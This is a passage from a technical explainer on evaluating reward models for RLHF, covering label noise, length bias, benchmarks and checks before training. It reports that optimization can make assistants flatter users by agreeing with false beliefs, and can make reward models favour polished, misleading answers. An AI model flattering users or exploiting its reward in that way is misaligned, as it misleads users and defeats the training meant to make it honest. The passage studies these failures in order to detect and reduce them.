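Other qualities also affect the scores, which weakens the effect. The effect vanishes if the original assistant almost never agrees with the false belief, because there is little to amplify. But even when corrections score higher on average, strong optimization can still favour flattery if a few flattering replies get extremely high scores. In experiments across several models and datasets, Shapira and colleagues found that reward gaps in favour of agreement were common and changed the assistants' behaviour in every configuration. They propose subtracting a penalty for agreement from the reward, just large enough to keep the assistant from agreeing more often than before training. This requires a way to recognize false beliefs, which is hard on contested subjects.

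A preference for longer replies is a simpler shared taste. In Wu's experiment, the correlation between a reply's score and its length was 0.16 with clean labels and 0.29 when 30% of the labels were reversed. As the evidence about content becomes noisier, the model relies more on length, which is easy to measure. Random error and shared bias are therefore not fully separate, because random error can make a model depend more on a shared bias.

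In Anthropic's reward model, crowdworkers' inconsistency had largely averaged out. The model chose the intended reply 86% of the time on a separate set of comparisons that its researchers had designed to test helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, while another laboratory had reported an average of 75% for people. But in its three most confident errors, including the one about US presidential elections, the model scored a polished, misleading answer above an admission of ignorance, as would be expected if crowdworkers shared a habit of not checking facts.

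### Why accuracy can fail to predict the assistant

Sometimes accuracy is a good guide. Liu, Yi and colleagues trained the same assistant by reinforcement learning with four reward models of similar size. People then compared its replies with the preferred replies in the relabelled dataset:

| Reward model | Accuracy on relabelled pairs | Assistant won | Tied | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beaver-7B | 46% | 51% | 24% | 25% |
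| Ziya-7B | 70% | 58% | 20% | 22% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 72% | 80% | 12% | 8% |
| Starling-7B | 78% | 80% | 18% | 2% |

Better reward models produced better assistants, but even a reward model that did worse than guessing produced an assistant that won twice as often as it lost against the old replies, which were evidently easy to beat. The average score during training was misleading. It was highest for the worst assistant and lowest for the best, which can happen because scores from different reward models have no common zero.

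*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among the top reward models, a higher RewardBench score went with worse results after reinforcement learning. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) has 1,865 prompts, each usually with one correct reply and three wrong ones. The team used 113 reward models to pick the best of 16 replies on seven standard tests of assistants, and found a correlation of 0.87 between a model's benchmark score and its results.

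With reinforcement learning, a reward model's benchmark score was a poor predictor of how much the assistant improved. Malik and colleagues trained one assistant with 17 different reward models. The assistant initially averaged 54.1 on nine tests, and decent reward models raised that to roughly 60, whether their benchmark scores were near 50 or near 68. Some of the highest-scoring reward models helped little or not at all. These had started from a different language model than the assistant had, or had been trained on different kinds of prompts. Malik and colleagues recommend applying a good reward model's training recipe to one's own model rather than downloading the highest-scoring one.

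One reason for the mismatch is that a benchmark contains other models' replies. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) separates accuracy on the assistant's own replies from accuracy on replies from elsewhere, and a reward model can do well on one and badly on the other. This matters for OpenAssistant's reward models, which were trained mostly on replies written by people. The same paper studies how widely a reward model's scores vary across an assistant's replies to one prompt. If a reward model gives four replies 1.03, 1.02, 1.01 and 1.00, it may have ordered them perfectly, but such small differences provide little signal for reinforcement learning.

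Accuracy also counts every pair equally, but optimization pushes the assistant toward the replies that score highest. A reward model that is right 90% of the time may make its mistakes on replies that almost never appear in the test set, and training will lead the assistant to produce those replies. The evaluation format can also favour one reward model over another, as Bansal and colleagues found when they picked the best of 64 replies.

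Finally, even a model that predicts people's choices perfectly may be the wrong target, because a ranking omits how much better one reply is than another, as Whitfill and Slocum showed. Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025), in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, prove that unlimited, error-free comparisons can leave an assistant far from the best one that training could produce. In their theory, an assistant can't always tell which of its problem-solving strategies suits a question. If nine questions in ten are easy and annotators prefer direct answers to those, training can discourage the double-checking that would have prevented a serious error on the tenth. The possible loss grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of strategies. The theorem covers the worst case, so the loss with ordinary datasets may be smaller.

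### Benchmarks for single replies and for conversations

RewardBench 2 scores are about 20 points lower than those on the original RewardBench, partly because a model must rank the correct reply above three wrong ones instead of one. A model that beats each wrong reply 90% of the time, independently, would beat all three only 73% of the time. Guessing would score 25%. The best model in the published results, an 8-billion-parameter version of Skywork-Reward-V2, scored 84.1%. It scored 98% on spotting off-topic replies but only 66% on judging whether replies followed precise instructions, such as avoiding a certain letter.

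Most of the benchmark's labels come from checks of correctness rather than from people's preferences, so annotator disagreement doesn't cap accuracy on them. One part tests ties directly, using questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. To do well, a model must score all the right answers above the wrong ones and keep the right answers' scores close together. A reward model trained on forced choices could easily fail this part.

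Tests of longer conversations are newer, and most don't measure how a reward model scores sibling replies. *RankJudge* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) has language models judge pairs of conversations about the same documents. One conversation in each pair contains a single planted flaw, such as contradicting an earlier turn or forgetting an instruction. The judge gets credit only if it correctly identifies the better conversation, the flawed turn and the type of flaw. The 21 judges spanned nearly 1,200 Elo points. On the usual scale, if the weakest judge had an even chance of solving a pair, the strongest would fail on it about once in a thousand tries. Several open-weight models ranked above leading proprietary ones, and rewriting the instructions for one mid-ranked judge didn't close the gap.

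Unlike an ordinary accuracy score, RankJudge makes lucky guesses rare because it requires finding the flaw. But Tang and colleagues generated both conversations in each pair with a language model. They also removed the most difficult pairs because many had faulty labels, so the test may leave out some valid but difficult cases.

*TurnWise* (2026) compares an assistant's reply late in a conversation with its reply to an equivalent single question, and finds that ability in conversation is distinct from ability on single prompts. The study tests assistants, not reward models, but it gives a reason to doubt that a reward model's accuracy on opening questions carries over to deeper turns. *MUSIC* (2025) notes that the multi-turn pairs in standard preference data differ only in the final turn, as sibling replies do, and trains a reward model with added pairs that differ across several turns. To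 test this model, the researchers used it to choose an assistant's reply at each turn and judged the whole conversation.

None of these benchmarks reports how accurately a reward model orders siblings at each depth of a tree. A team would have to measure this itself, and annotators may agree too little for the measurement to be reliable. In *DistressBench* (2026), a test of support for people in crisis, clinicians' labels for the same conversations had a kappa of 0.64 for the final turn but about 0.03 when they labeled each turn. The researchers withdrew their analysis of how performance changed over a conversation.

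### Checks before using a reward model trained on a tree

The following checks need a few hundred new human judgements and some held-out trees. With 400 independent pairs, an accuracy near 72% has a margin of error of about 4 points, which is too wide to detect small differences between reward models.

1. Measure accuracy and agreement on the same pairs, with the same treatment of ties. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) recommends estimating the ceiling from half of the annotators and testing the model against the other half. If the model clearly exceeds the ceiling, the likely causes are a leak between training and test data or a badly estimated ceiling, not superhuman judgement.
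2. Report accuracy separately for pairs on which annotators were unanimous and pairs on which they split. A model that scores 95% on the first group and 55% on the second is more useful than one that scores 75% on both.
3. Group the pairs by score gap and compare the predicted preference with the actual share of votes. Anthropic's model trained only on helpfulness data passed this test well, while the one trained on helpfulness and harmlessness together was slightly under-confident.
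4. Break down accuracy by depth, and measure agreement at each depth too. Otherwise a fall in accuracy at later turns could come from the model or from the annotators.
5. Test how often simply choosing the longer reply matches the annotators, then check the model on pairs where they preferred the shorter one.
6. Write questions with and without a false belief in the user's message. If stating the belief raises the score of a reply that endorses it relative to one that corrects it, the model has learned to reward flattery.
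7. Have people compare several replies from the assistant that the reward model will train. This matters most when the tree contains replies by people or by older models.
8. Let the reward model pick the best of 4, 16 and 64 replies, and have people compare the picks. If the scores keep rising after people stop noticing an improvement, stronger optimization will probably do harm.
9. Train a second reward model on the other half of the trees and use it to monitor a short reinforcement learning run. When Bai and colleagues did this with halves of their dataset, the two models' scores rose together for about 150,000 training samples. After that, the model providing the rewards gave the assistant higher scores than the other one did. Both halves came from the same annotators, so this check can catch one model's accidental errors but not a bias that the annotators share.
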